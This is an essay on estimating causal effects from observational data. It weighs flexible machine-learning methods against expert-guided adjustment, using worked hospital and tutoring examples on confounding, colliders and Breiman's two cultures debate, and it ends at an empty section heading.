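# Flexible Machine Learning or Expert Knowledge: The Dispute over Estimating Causal Effects

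## Estimating a causal effect without an experiment

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that estimates what a treatment or policy does to the people who receive it. The most trusted method is a randomised experiment, which assigns the treatment at random. Often researchers cannot run one. It may cost too much or be unethical, as with an experiment that made half its subjects smoke. Researchers then rely on observational data, such as hospital records, surveys or school registers, in which doctors, officials or the people themselves decided who got the treatment. The treated and untreated groups in such data usually differed before the treatment began, so researchers have to adjust for those differences before comparing outcomes.

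Statisticians disagree about whether algorithms or investigators should decide how to adjust. Keele and Small (2021) compare two approaches in *Comparing Covariate Prioritization via Matching to Machine Learning Methods for Causal Inference*. In the first, machine learning algorithms do the adjusting with little guidance from the investigator, on the assumption that "flexible fits are better than substantive knowledge". A fit is flexible when the data determine the shape of the relation between, say, age and survival, whereas an older method would assume a straight line. Substantive knowledge is what people who study a subject know about how its variables affect one another, such as a cardiologist's sense of which patients get sent for surgery and why. In the second approach, investigators use that knowledge to guide the adjustment.

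A doctor who reads that a drug cuts deaths by five percentage points, or a minister who reads that a training scheme raises wages, is relying, usually unknowingly, on somebody's choice between these approaches. A poor adjustment can get even the direction of an effect wrong. The mistake may also never be discovered because, while a weather forecast can be checked the next day, nobody can see how the treated patients would have done without the treatment.

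### Potential outcomes

Suppose a patient may or may not receive a drug. Let $Y(1)$ be her outcome with the drug and $Y(0)$ her outcome without it, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0. These are her potential outcomes, and the effect of the drug on her is the difference, $Y(1) - Y(0)$. She either takes the drug or she doesn't, so we can observe only one of the two. Zhao (2022), in *Lecture Notes on Causal Inference*, traces the notation to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 thesis on randomised experiments. Donald Rubin later extended it to observational studies.

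The notation assumes that the drug has no versions that work differently, and that her outcome does not depend on whether her neighbour took it. The second assumption is reasonable for a heart drug but plainly not for a vaccine.

Since nobody can observe an individual effect, researchers estimate averages. The average effect is the mean difference over the whole population, $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, where $E$ is an average. The average effect on the treated is the same mean over only those who got the treatment, $E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid A = 1]$, where $A$ is 1 for the treated and 0 for everyone else. The two can differ when a treatment helps some people more than others. If surgeons mostly operate on the patients who would benefit, the effect on the treated will be larger than the overall average. A hospital reviewing its current practice needs the effect on the treated, while a ministry considering giving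 the treatment to everyone needs the overall average.

### Confounding, in 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same disease, 400 of whom received a drug.

| | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 100 | 10 (10%) | 500 | 75 (15%) |
| Severe cases | 300 | 120 (40%) | 100 | 45 (45%) |
| All patients | 400 | 130 (32.5%) | 600 | 120 (20%) |

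The drug looks dangerous in the bottom row, where the death rate is 12.5 points higher among treated patients. But among mild cases and severe cases taken separately, the death rate is 5 points lower for the treated. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because doctors gave the drug to three quarters of the severe cases and only a sixth of the mild ones, so the treated group had a larger share of patients who were already likely to die. Severity is a confounder, a variable that affects both who gets the treatment and the outcome.

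Adjustment means comparing similar patients and then averaging the results. Of the 1,000 patients, 600 were mild cases and 400 were severe. If all of them had taken the drug, and each group had died at the rate of its treated members, the overall death rate would have been 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%. If none had taken it, and each group had died at the rate of its untreated members, the rate would have been 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 45% = 27%. The drug is therefore estimated to lower the death rate by 5 percentage points on average. For the treated patients alone, a quarter of whom were mild cases, the death rates are 32.5% with the drug and 37.5% without it. The difference is again 5 points because the drug helps both groups equally in this invented hospital.

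### Ignorability and overlap

That calculation used the untreated severe cases to stand in for the treated severe cases, as though the two had differed in nothing but the drug. The assumption behind it is called ignorability: among units alike on the measured covariates, treatment is as good as random. (A covariate is any characteristic recorded before treatment.) In symbols, with $X$ for the covariates,

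$$Y(a) \perp A \mid X \quad \text{for } a = 0, 1,$$

which reads: given $X$, knowing whether someone got the treatment carries no information about either of her potential outcomes. Other authors call the same condition exchangeability, unconfoundedness or "no unmeasured confounders".

The calculation also needs overlap, the condition that every kind of unit has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated:

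$$0 < P(A = 1 \mid X = x) < 1 \quad \text{for every } x.$$

If the doctors had given the drug to every severe case, there would have been no untreated severe cases for comparison, and any estimate of the drug's effect on severe cases would have been a guess based on the mild ones. Researchers can at least check for this problem. In the lecture slides *Causal Inference*, Zhao (2020) recommends always checking overlap, for instance by comparing histograms of the covariates in the treated and untreated groups, and defining the study population accordingly.

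No such check exists for ignorability, as the table shows. Under ignorability, the 500 mild patients who went without the drug would have died at the 10% rate of the treated mild patients had they taken it, so there would have been 50 deaths instead of 75. But suppose doctors had withheld the drug from mild patients with weak kidneys, whom it harms, and nobody had recorded kidney health. Then 100 of the 500 might have died on the drug. If everything else were unchanged, the average effect over all 1,000 patients would be exactly zero, because the drug would have caused 25 more deaths among these patients and prevented 25 among the rest. Every number in the table would stay the same. The two cases differ only in what would have happened to untreated patients had they taken the drug, so collecting more records of the same kind would not help to tell them apart.

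Randomisation solves this problem because a coin toss does not depend on a patient's kidney health. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal inference for anthropologists, explains that randomisation makes the groups comparable on average in both measured and unmeasured characteristics. Without randomisation, the case for ignorability has to come from outside the data.

Zhao's lecture notes describe a 1960s study of smoking and lung cancer that compared 36,975 pairs, each a heavy smoker and a nonsmoker who were alike in age, race, religion, education, exposure to dust and fumes at work, and other characteristics. In 122 pairs exactly one of the two died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those it was the smoker. The statistician Ronald Fisher had objected to earlier evidence, arguing that smokers might differ genetically from nonsmokers and that the same genes might cause the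 cancer. The objection was logically sound, since nobody had matched on genes. Zhao writes that it failed because the association is too strong for a difference in genes to explain away, a point that Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out in 1959. An argument about how strong a hidden confounder would have to be, and whether such a confounder was plausible, settled the dispute.

Some statisticians think that observational records rarely support this kind of reasoning. Frank Harrell, a biostatistician, argues in *Causal by Design* (2026) that an observational study has a chance of reliably comparing therapies only if researchers designed it for that purpose in advance. His position is stricter than either side's in the dispute over flexible methods, since both sides usually start by assuming ignorability.

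### Identification and estimation

Granting ignorability and overlap leads to a formula. For the average outcome without treatment it takes three steps:

$$E[Y(0)] = E\{E[Y(0) \mid X]\} = E\{E[Y(0) \mid A = 0, X]\} = E\{E[Y \mid A = 0, X]\}.$$

The first step splits the population into groups with the same covariates and averages over the groups. The second uses ignorability: within a group, the untreated have the same average $Y(0)$ as everybody else. The third holds because for an untreated person $Y(0)$ is simply the outcome $Y$ that somebody recorded. Overlap ensures that each group contains untreated people to average over. The same steps for $Y(1)$, and a subtraction, give

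$$E[Y(1) - Y(0)] = E\{E[Y \mid A = 1, X] - E[Y \mid A = 0, X]\}.$$

The left side of the equation is a quantity nobody can observe, but the right side can be calculated from enough data. An effect is identified when an equation like this holds under the causal assumptions, so that unlimited data would reveal the effect. If the assumptions are false, the right side still has a value, but it is the wrong one. *A causal roadmap for generating high-quality real-world evidence*, a guide to medical studies, calls the difference between the two sides the "causal gap" and leaves researchers to judge from background knowledge how large it might be.

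Estimation means computing the right-hand side from limited data. With a single yes-or-no covariate, this is the arithmetic done above. Twenty such covariates define more than a million kinds of patient, so a hospital with 1,000 records will have no patients of most kinds. The analyst then has to borrow information from similar patients, and methods differ mainly in how they do this.

Regression borrows by means of an outcome model, a formula that predicts the outcome from treatment and covariates. The basic version adds up separate contributions. For the hospital, with $X = 1$ for severe cases, it gives

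$$E[Y \mid A, X] = 0.15 - 0.05A + 0.30X,$$

and the analyst reads the effect, 5 points fewer deaths, off the number in front of $A$. That reading depends on the formula having the right shape. A more general version fits any outcome model the analyst likes, predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment, and averages the difference.

Matching pairs each treated unit with a similar untreated one and compares their outcomes. The analyst defines similarity, usually with a distance measure that combines all the covariates, and then checks whether the matched groups are alike. Experts can require especially close matches on the covariates they judge most important, which is called covariate prioritisation. In the hospital, all 100 treated mild cases are easy to match. There are only 100 untreated severe cases for the 300 treated ones, so the analyst must either use each untreated case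 three times or drop 200 treated patients. Dropping them changes the group for which the study estimates the effect.

Weighting relies on the propensity score, the probability of being treated given the covariates. It is 1/6 for the mild cases and 3/4 for the severe ones. Each treated patient gets a weight of one divided by that probability, so a treated mild case counts as six patients and a treated severe case as one and a third. The weighted deaths among the treated come to 10 × 6 + 120 × 4/3 = 220 per 1,000, or 22%. Untreated patients get a weight of one divided by the probability of going without treatment, which gives 27%. Both figures match the adjustment by hand, as expected from a proposition in Zhao's lecture notes. When the covariates take only a few values and the analyst estimates every group separately, averaging predicted outcomes and weighting by the propensity score give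 identical answers. The answers differ once there are too many groups to estimate separately and a model has to fill the gaps. Weighting has its own weakness when overlap is thin, because a treated patient who had a 1% chance of treatment counts as a hundred people.

### Three sources of error

Zhao, Keele and Small (2019), in *Comment*, a short response to a competition between causal inference methods, split the error of any such estimate into three parts:

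$$\text{estimate} - \text{true effect} = \text{hidden bias} + \text{misspecification bias} + \text{statistical noise}.$$

Zhao's own lecture notes call the first two "design bias" and "modelling bias" and spell out the algebra. Let $\tau$ be the true effect, $\tau_{\text{adj}}$ the value of the identification formula with unlimited data, $\tau_{\text{model}}$ the value the analyst's chosen model would reach with unlimited data, and $\hat\tau$ the number the analyst reports. Then

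$$\hat\tau - \tau = (\tau_{\text{adj}} - \tau) + (\tau_{\text{model}} - \tau_{\text{adj}}) + (\hat\tau - \tau_{\text{model}}).$$

Hidden bias, the first bracket, is the error from unmeasured confounders. If the hospital data had no column for severity, the comparison would be 32.5% against 20%, and the estimate would be off by 17.5 points. Even the most sophisticated algorithm could fit those two percentages perfectly and still produce an estimate that the drug increases deaths. Hernán (2019), in *Comment*, gives a more realistic example. Low birth weight is associated with lower IQ in children, but perhaps only because some harmful event in the womb causes both. If so, and the dataset has no record of such events, every method will find an effect of birth weight that does not exist. Adjusting for the wrong variable can cause similar errors, for instance when that variable is a collider,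 meaning one that two other variables affect.

Misspecification bias, the second bracket, is the error from giving the statistical model the wrong shape. Suppose another hospital grades severity 0, 1 or 2, with 100 patients in each grade, and its drug has no effect. Death rates are 10%, 10% and 50% in the three grades, and doctors treat 10%, 10% and 50% of the patients. Severity is recorded and ignorability holds, so the effect, which is zero, is identified. But an analyst who runs the basic regression, with risk rising in a straight line from grade to grade, would wrongly estimate that the drug raises deaths by nearly 6 percentage points. The line underestimates the risk in grade 2, where most of the treated patients are, and the regression attributes the excess deaths to the drug. A model that lets each grade have its own death rate gives the right answer.

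The remaining source of error is statistical noise, which comes from chance differences in which patients turned up. Ten of the 100 treated mild cases died in the first hospital, but with the same underlying risk it could easily have been 6 or 14. Noise shrinks as the sample grows, but the two biases don't. *Causal inference taking into account unobserved confounding* (2017) derives the bias that remains in a regression estimator as the number of observations goes to infinity. This bias is the sum of one part due to unobserved confounding and another due to using the wrong model.

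A more flexible fit can reduce the second bracket but may make the third worse, because a model that assumes less has to learn more from the same patients. Much of the skill in machine learning lies in balancing the two. Flexibility has no direct effect on the first bracket because, as Zhao points out, hidden bias is fixed once researchers have decided how to collect the data, before anyone picks an algorithm. It can have an indirect effect, though. An analyst whose method handles hundreds of covariates can adjust for more of what the hospital recorded, and some of those extra variables may be confounders that a simpler analysis would have left out. But the analyst can't tell from the fit whether a variable is a confounder or something that does harm when adjusted for.

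How much flexible methods can help therefore depends on how large misspecification bias is in real studies compared with hidden bias. Zhao ranks study design far above modelling and advises researchers with ordinary applications to save their time for design and data collection. Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2019), who organised the competition, agreed in *Rejoinder* that hidden bias is probably often the larger of the two, but they did not think this solved the smaller problem. A researcher whose design has removed all hidden bias still has to choose a method for computing the effect, and several widely used methods did badly in the competition, where the simulated data contained no hidden bias.

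## What "black box", "flexible" and "expert-guided" mean

"Black box" can mean that a method runs automatically, that nobody can understand how it works, or that it uses no knowledge of the subject. A method can have one of these properties without the others, so an objection to one kind of black box may not apply to another. Much of the vocabulary comes from Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, mostly on prediction problems.

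### Breiman's two cultures

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) described nature itself as a black box. Input variables $x$, such as a patient's age and blood tests, go in one side, and a response $y$, such as survival, comes out the other. Statisticians want to predict future responses and to learn how nature connects $x$ to $y$.

What Breiman called the data modelling culture starts by assuming what is inside the box. The analyst writes down a formula with some unknown numbers and a term for random noise, for example

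$$y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_Mx_M + \varepsilon,$$

then estimates the numbers and checks how well the formula fits. The algorithmic modelling culture treats the inside of the box as unknown and looks for any function $f(x)$ that predicts $y$ accurately in cases the analyst has set aside. Its tools include neural networks and decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second.

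Breiman preferred algorithms partly because conclusions from a data model are about the model, and apply to nature only if the model resembles it, which analysts often didn't check. In one study, a well-known statistician looked for sex discrimination in a university's salaries by running a linear regression of salary on sex and about 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient for sex was statistically significant, and people took this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman complained that the analysis had focused on the model and neglected the problem, including whether such data could answer the question.

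Standard tests of fit can fail to detect that a model is wrong. Breiman simulated data with seven input variables and a known amount of curvature, and the tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. He therefore wanted to judge models by how well they predict.

Breiman's main example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the standard data model for yes-or-no outcomes, reduced this to 17.4%, and a random forest, which takes the majority prediction of many randomly varied decision trees, reduced it to 12.3%. The two methods also ranked different variables as most important. Logistic regression using only its own top two variables had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone survives. A random forest using just one of the forest's top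 two variables had an error rate of 14.3%, whichever of the two it used. Breiman concluded that models that predict more accurately give more reliable information about the underlying mechanism.

That conclusion is premature for anyone interested in causes. The forest's two top variables were highly correlated, and a doctor could use either in place of the other to predict who will die. But the error rates don't show which of them, if either, it would help to change.

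### Cox and Efron reply

In one of the comments the journal printed alongside the essay, David Cox, an Oxford statistician, accepted that a black box may be best for short-term economic forecasts or flood warnings, where the near future resembles the recent past. But he pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions quite different from those behind the data, such as what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. That is a causal question, and the held-out cases, like the rest of the data, come from a world in which doctors had not made that cut. Cox did not want fit to be the main basis for choosing a model. He also suspected that weak data and poor study design limit conclusions more often than ineffective analysis does, which is close to Zhao's ranking of design above modelling.

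Bradley Efron of Stanford wrote that the essay looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He argued that prediction is enough for a post office that wants to read handwritten addresses, but that the ultimate purpose of most statistical surveys is to find causes. He also offered a rule that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers can easily pick favourable examples without meaning to, or put more effort into tuning the exciting new method than the dull old one.

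In his rejoinder, Breiman conceded more than the essay's reputation suggests. He agreed with Cox about the X-rays, writing that when data are scarce and a decision is due, it is reasonable to build a model from the available data, common sense and subject-matter knowledge. But he still held that accuracy is a reason to trust a model. Against Efron, he argued that science moves towards complexity, and that physicists accept general relativity and quantum mechanics although both are harder to interpret than Newton's laws. The comparison is a poor defence of random forests, because relativity, though difficult, is a theory, and physicists did not arrive at it by letting an algorithm search through measurements.

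Later readers have found that Breiman's categories combine separate things. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, separates using algorithms from judging them by prediction. Testing on held-out cases assumes that future cases will be statistically like the old ones, which Kass considers reasonable in much of business and technology but "staggeringly strange" in most of science. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) objects that Breiman kept treating data models as though they all had simple fixed formulas. The equation $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$ is a data model even if the data determine the whole shape of $f$.

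### Models of how the data arise

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, at first thought Breiman was contrasting descriptions of data with models of the process that produced them. After rereading the essay, he concluded in *Causally Colored Reflections* (2020) that both cultures only describe data, one with models that people can interpret, such as regressions, and the other with models that they can't, such as forests and neural networks. A regression might at least have a causal interpretation, but only if somebody supplies causal assumptions from outside the data. Pearl argues that answering policy questions requires either experimental data or assumptions about what an experiment would find.

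Pearl writes that an algorithm nobody can interpret can still safely do the predicting once researchers have used a causal model to determine what to estimate and how to remove the bias. In the terms used earlier, they use knowledge for identification and the algorithm for estimation.

Experts on the same subject may draw different causal diagrams. *Statistical Modeling: The Three Cultures* (Daoud and Dubhashi, 2020) gives the example of famine. Thomas Malthus held that population outgrows the food supply and that the shortage causes famine. Amartya Sen showed that people can starve amid plentiful food if they lose their incomes and can't buy it. A government that believes Malthus will try to grow more food, while one that believes Sen will try to protect the incomes of the poor. Daoud and Dubhashi see a hybrid culture emerging in which researchers use machine learning as one step of a causal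 analysis, though someone still has to draw the diagram.

Breiman's scheme also has no clear place for mechanistic models, whose equations come from a scientific theory of the process being studied, such as the spread of a disease. Ordinary regressions, by contrast, usually assume straight-line relationships for convenience. Researchers can also combine theory with flexible methods, for instance by using theory for the parts of a process they understand and a flexible fit for the rest.

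### Four properties that can come apart

As before, a method is flexible when the data determine the shape of the fit. It is automated when it runs with little or no input from the investigator, opaque when a person cannot tell from the fitted model how each variable affects the result, and free of theory when no knowledge of the subject has shaped it. A typical black-box method is automated and opaque, while an expert-guided one relies on theory where the investigator has to make a choice.

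| | Flexible | Automated | Opaque | Free of theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on every available variable | No | Yes | No | Nearly |
| BART with default settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly |
| Matching with expert priorities | Yes | No | No | No |
| Disease-transmission model | No | No | No | No |
| Breiman's chlorine detector | Yes | Partly | No | No |

The salary study is close to the first row. The only knowledge of how universities set salaries that went into it was the list of variables. The method looks careful and scientific because anyone can read the estimated gap between men's and women's pay off the formula. Replacing the formula with a black box would lose that readable number but little expert guidance.

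BART (Bayesian additive regression trees) adds up many small decision trees to predict an outcome. The user supplies the variables and can leave everything else to the software. A person could read any one of the trees but not the sum of a few hundred. In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) argue that machine learning models are opaque in this way because they have too many variables for anyone to draw and because their curved relations don't reduce to a weighted sum like that of a linear regression. BART also belongs to both of Breiman's cultures, since it is a probability model with explicit noise and a flexible algorithm.

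Matching counts as flexible because it doesn't require a formula for how the outcome depends on the covariates. It becomes expert-guided through covariate prioritisation, for example when a surgeon insists on especially close matches on age and severity of injury. A computer can also do the matching automatically, weighting all covariates by a standard formula. Keele and Small therefore describe their comparison as a test of prioritisation rather than matching itself.

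A disease-transmission model divides a population of $N$ people into $S$ who can still catch the disease, $I$ who are infectious, and $R$ who have recovered. In its simplest form,

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{SI}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I,$$

where $\beta$ measures how fast infectious people infect others and $\gamma$ how fast they recover. Every term has a meaning that an epidemiologist can explain, and the data have no say in the shape of the equations. Yet the theory does not guarantee a good answer. Early in an epidemic almost everybody can still catch the disease, so $S \approx N$ and

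$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx (\beta - \gamma)I.$$

Infections then grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - \gamma$. The modeller can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately, so has to get one of them from another source.

Zhao (2021), in *Statistical Modeling: Returning to Its Roots*, criticises early studies of COVID-19 that plugged in rough guesses for such numbers and ignored how uncertain they were. One Oxford group assumed that only 0.1% of people were at risk of severe disease. The smaller that share, the more infections are needed to explain the same number of deaths, and the group's model allowed for half of the British population to have caught the virus by 19 March 2020. Data from China and Italy already pointed to a much higher risk of death. Zhao adds that a simple regression would have been enough to estimate the growth rate, which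 some very influential studies got wrong.

The last row of the table comes from Breiman's own consulting. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted a way to tell whether a compound contained chlorine without paying a chemist to study its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments into which the molecule breaks. The team had spectra for 30,000 compounds of known structure. Standard methods were hard to apply because the spectra varied in length, so the team turned the known hallmarks of chlorine into 1,500 yes-or-no questions about a spectrum and used an algorithm to build a decision tree from them. The tree was 95% accurate both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. Breiman gave this as an example of how he came to favour algorithms, but it is equally a success for expert guidance.

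### Can enough data replace theory?

Anderson (2008), the editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, made the boldest claim for theory-free methods. In *The End of Theory*, he argued that very large datasets were making the usual cycle of hypothesis, model and test obsolete. "Correlation is enough," he wrote, and "the numbers speak for themselves." His examples were Google, which could rank web pages by counting links without knowing why one page was better than another, and the geneticist Craig Venter, who had sequenced DNA from the ocean and the air and discovered thousands of species he could say almost nothing about.

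Neither example estimates the effect of a treatment. Anderson's claim fails for that purpose because, as with the invented hospital, more records of the same kind would not help. Even the Venter example depends on theory. An unfamiliar DNA sequence is evidence of a new species only because biologists already know how DNA varies within and between species.

Philosophers of science have made the second point more generally. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) uses the term "theory-free ideal" for the belief that science should minimise or even eliminate theoretical input. Theory here includes any prior idea of what the phenomenon is, and Andrews argues that it enters when researchers formulate the problem, collect the data, design and train the model, and judge the result. In the hospital example, somebody had to decide whether to record severity, where to draw the line between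 mild and severe, and how long to wait before counting a patient as a survivor. The results of any algorithm applied to the finished spreadsheet depend on all these decisions.

Andrews also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which are mathematical results about learning from data. For example, suppose a hospital knows whether each kind of patient survives, except for one kind that it has never treated. If every possible pattern of survival is equally likely, the untreated kind survives in half of the patterns that fit the records, so any prediction rule is right half the time. A rule can do better only if the world has some regularity, such as similar patients having similar outcomes, and the rule is built on it.

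Two case studies support the argument. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is flexible and opaque, but its designers built in a lot of biological knowledge. They gave it information about related proteins and their evolution, and during training they penalised shapes that violate the known geometry of chemical bonds. Andrews contrasts this with a popular way of studying gene activity in single cells, in which software reduces data with up to hundreds of thousands of dimensions to a two-dimensional plot. Researchers have promoted it as letting the data reveal their own structure. When Tara Chari and Lior Pachter ran a known shape through the procedure, they could not recover it from the plot, which also contained groupings that were absent from the original.

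These cases show that theory can help and that its absence can do harm, but not that every successful model needs it. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in a later version of their paper, accept that scientists need theory to use a machine learning model but deny that they need it to build one. By theory they mean knowledge of the particular field, including its vocabulary and background assumptions. The assumption that similar cases have similar outcomes would not count, because it isn't specific to any field. BART is a good example for their side under this definition, because the same program with the same default settings can analyse data on heart patients or schoolchildren. They also complain that Andrews moves between claiming that machine learning always contains theory and claiming that it should.

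A distinction that Termine and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch resolves much of this disagreement. Machine learning depends on theory externally, because somebody must choose variables that are relevant to the question, but it can do without theory internally, because nobody has to specify how those variables depend on one another. In a causal study, an external choice that leaves out a confounder produces hidden bias, which no algorithm can repair afterwards. Internal choices affect misspecification bias, and a flexible method may well make them better than an expert who assumes straight-line relationships.

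### Strong and weak claims

The strong version of the case for flexible methods is that enough data and a good algorithm make subject knowledge unnecessary, even for deciding what to adjust for. Anderson came close to saying this. In the weak version, which is roughly Pearl's position, people who know the subject choose the question, the treatment and the covariates, and a flexible method then does the fitting without further instructions. The main argument for the weak version is that experts may know that age affects survival but rarely know the shape of the relationship.

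The strong version of the case for expertise is that people who know the subject should steer the analysis throughout, and that nobody should trust an automated or opaque method to estimate an effect. Cox leaned toward this view when he wrote that automatic methods of choosing a model "are to be shunned", though he allowed that they were sometimes unavoidable. The weaker version is that subject knowledge is indispensable for choosing covariates and can also improve the estimate afterwards, for example by identifying the few covariates on which the groups must be most alike.

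Supporters of the two weak claims agree about who should choose the covariates but disagree about whether expert guidance improves on what a flexible method does alone with the same covariates. Keele and Small similarly ask whether investigators do better with subject-matter expertise or with flexible algorithms "that need no input from experts".

Evidence can therefore count against one claim without affecting a related one. If BART wins a contest on simulated data with no hidden bias, that supports the weak case for flexibility but not the strong one, because the organisers have already made sure that the data include the right covariates. If BART fails because nobody recorded a confounder, that counts against the strong case, but it counts against the weak one only if an expert with the same data would have done better.

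## Why a good fit cannot show which variables to adjust for

Under both weak claims, people who know the subject choose the covariates. The main argument for this has three premises and applies however good the algorithm is. First, a method that fits data can at best learn the joint distribution of the recorded variables, meaning how often each combination of values occurs. Second, different causal structures can produce exactly the same joint distribution. Third, those structures can imply different effects of the treatment. If all three premises are true, even a perfect fit does not determine the effect.

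The first premise is nearly a definition of fitting, and it still holds when a model is tested on held-out cases. The other two need an example, and the invented hospital can serve as one.

### One table, two effects

Adjusting for severity changed the drug's estimated effect from a 12.5-point increase in deaths to a 5-point reduction. The adjustment was right because severity came before treatment and influenced who got the drug.

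Suppose instead that the same numbers came from a trial. Researchers gave the drug to 400 patients picked at random, and a nurse graded the severity of every case a week later. Of the treated patients, 75% had severe disease, against 17% of the untreated, because the drug makes the disease worse. Since the drug was assigned at random, the unadjusted comparison is correct, and the drug raises the death rate by 12.5 percentage points. Adjusting for severity would hide this worsening of the disease, which is the main way the drug kills patients.

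The two hospitals arrive at the same joint distribution by different routes. With $S$ for severity, $A$ for treatment and $Y$ for death,

$$P(S)\,P(A \mid S)\,P(Y \mid A, S) = P(A)\,P(S \mid A)\,P(Y \mid A, S).$$

On the left, doctors choose treatment in response to severity, while on the right, treatment comes first and severity follows. The proportion of patients who had mild cases, took the drug and died is 0.6 × 1/6 × 0.1 = 0.01 on the left and 0.4 × 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.01 on the right, or 10 in 1,000 in both. The proportions for every other combination of severity, treatment and outcome also match. BART would therefore make the same predictions whichever hospital's records it was trained on, and would do equally well on new patients, even though one hospital should keep using the drug and the other should stop.

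A fitted model's importance scores don't show which variables matter either. These scores measure how much each variable contributes to the model's predictions, and researchers sometimes use them to look for risk factors. *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) tested the scores on simulated data with nine predictors and a known causal structure. Variables that were strongly correlated with the outcome and important in producing it got low scores in both random forests and neural networks. If smoking causes tar deposits and the deposits cause disease, adding smoking to a model that already includes the deposits doesn't improve its predictions.

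### Causal diagrams and colliders

A causal diagram shows the difference between the two hospitals. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. In the first hospital an arrow runs from severity to the drug, and in the second it runs from the drug to severity.

A path between two variables is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. In a chain, $X \to Z \to Y$, or a fork, $X \leftarrow Z \to Y$, the path creates an association between $X$ and $Y$, and adjusting for $Z$ removes it. In $X \to Z \leftarrow Y$, where $Z$ is a collider, the path creates an association only after adjusting for $Z$. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, give the example of a sprinkler that runs on a timer, regardless of the weather. A neighbour who knows only whether it rained learns nothing about the sprinkler. But if the grass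 is wet and the day has been sunny, the sprinkler has probably been on.

Pearl's backdoor criterion turns these facts into a rule for choosing covariates. The covariates should block every path between treatment and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the treatment, and none should be a consequence of the treatment.

One simple rule is to adjust for everything recorded before treatment and nothing recorded after it, which requires only the date of each record. This rule gives the right answer in both hospitals, but it fails when a collider comes before the treatment.

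Suppose researchers want to know how tutoring, $T$, affects an exam score, $Y$. They have a reading score, $W$, from before the tutoring began. Nobody has recorded the parents' ambition, $U_1$, or the child's aptitude, $U_2$. The truth is

$$T = U_1 + e_1, \qquad W = U_1 + U_2 + e_3, \qquad Y = 0.5T + U_2 + e_2,$$

where $U_1$, $U_2$ and the three noise terms are independent, with variance 1. Ambitious parents buy more tutoring and also read to their children. Aptitude helps with both the reading test and the exam. The true effect of a unit of tutoring is 0.5.

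Since every variable is a sum of independent terms,

$$\text{Var}(T) = 2, \quad \text{Var}(W) = 3, \quad \text{Cov}(T,W) = 1, \quad \text{Cov}(Y,T) = 1, \quad \text{Cov}(Y,W) = 1.5.$$

A regression of $Y$ on $T$ alone gives $\text{Cov}(Y,T)/\text{Var}(T) = 1/2$, which is correct. Adding $W$ changes the coefficient on $T$ to

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(Y,T)\,\text{Var}(W) - \text{Cov}(Y,W)\,\text{Cov}(T,W)}{\text{Var}(T)\,\text{Var}(W) - \text{Cov}(T,W)^2} = \frac{1 \times 3 - 1.5 \times 1}{2 \times 3 - 1^2} = 0.3.$$

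The reading score is a collider between ambition and aptitude. Among children with the same score, those with more ambitious parents tend to have less aptitude, because ambition accounts for more of their score. These children also get more tutoring, so at a given score, each extra unit of tutoring goes with 0.2 units less aptitude, and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

The regression that gives the wrong answer also fits better. Tutoring alone explains 20% of the variance in exam scores, and tutoring plus the reading score explains 36%. Anyone who chose between the two regressions by predictive accuracy would pick the biased one.

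It gets worse, because in another world the same data would make 0.3 the right answer. Let the reading score have variance 3, and let

$$T = \tfrac{1}{3}W + v_1, \qquad Y = 0.3T + 0.4W + v_2,$$

with independent noise of variance 5/3 and 1.6. Here teachers use the reading score to decide who gets tutoring, and reading ability helps in the exam. The score is an ordinary confounder, and leaving it out gives 0.5, which is now wrong. All the variances and covariances are the same as before. If the noise is normally distributed the two joint distributions are identical, so no statistical test on these three variables could tell the two worlds apart. A teacher at the school might.

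### Problems that leave no trace in the data

Hernán notes that covariates that create bias when adjusted for are generally statistically indistinguishable from confounders, for which adjustment removes bias. He gives three cases in which only subject knowledge can help, to explain what a contest on simulated data has to leave out.

One mistake is adjusting for a variable that introduces bias. Besides colliders, such variables include mediators, which carry part of the treatment's effect, as severity does in the second hospital. They also include instruments, which affect the treatment but have no other connection with the outcome. If some confounders are missing, adjusting for an instrument can amplify the bias. The adjustment removes variation in treatment that didn't come from the missing confounders, so those confounders account for more of what remains.

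Another problem is a missing confounder, as with birth weight and IQ, and the last is selection into the data. Suppose a study of low birth weight and IQ drops children with no IQ measurement, and the chance that a measurement is missing depends on the mother's IQ and the child's birth weight. Being in the dataset is then a collider, and analysing only the children in it amounts to adjusting for that collider. The analyst cannot remove this bias by dropping a variable, because it arose before the analyst received the data.

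### The causal hierarchy theorem

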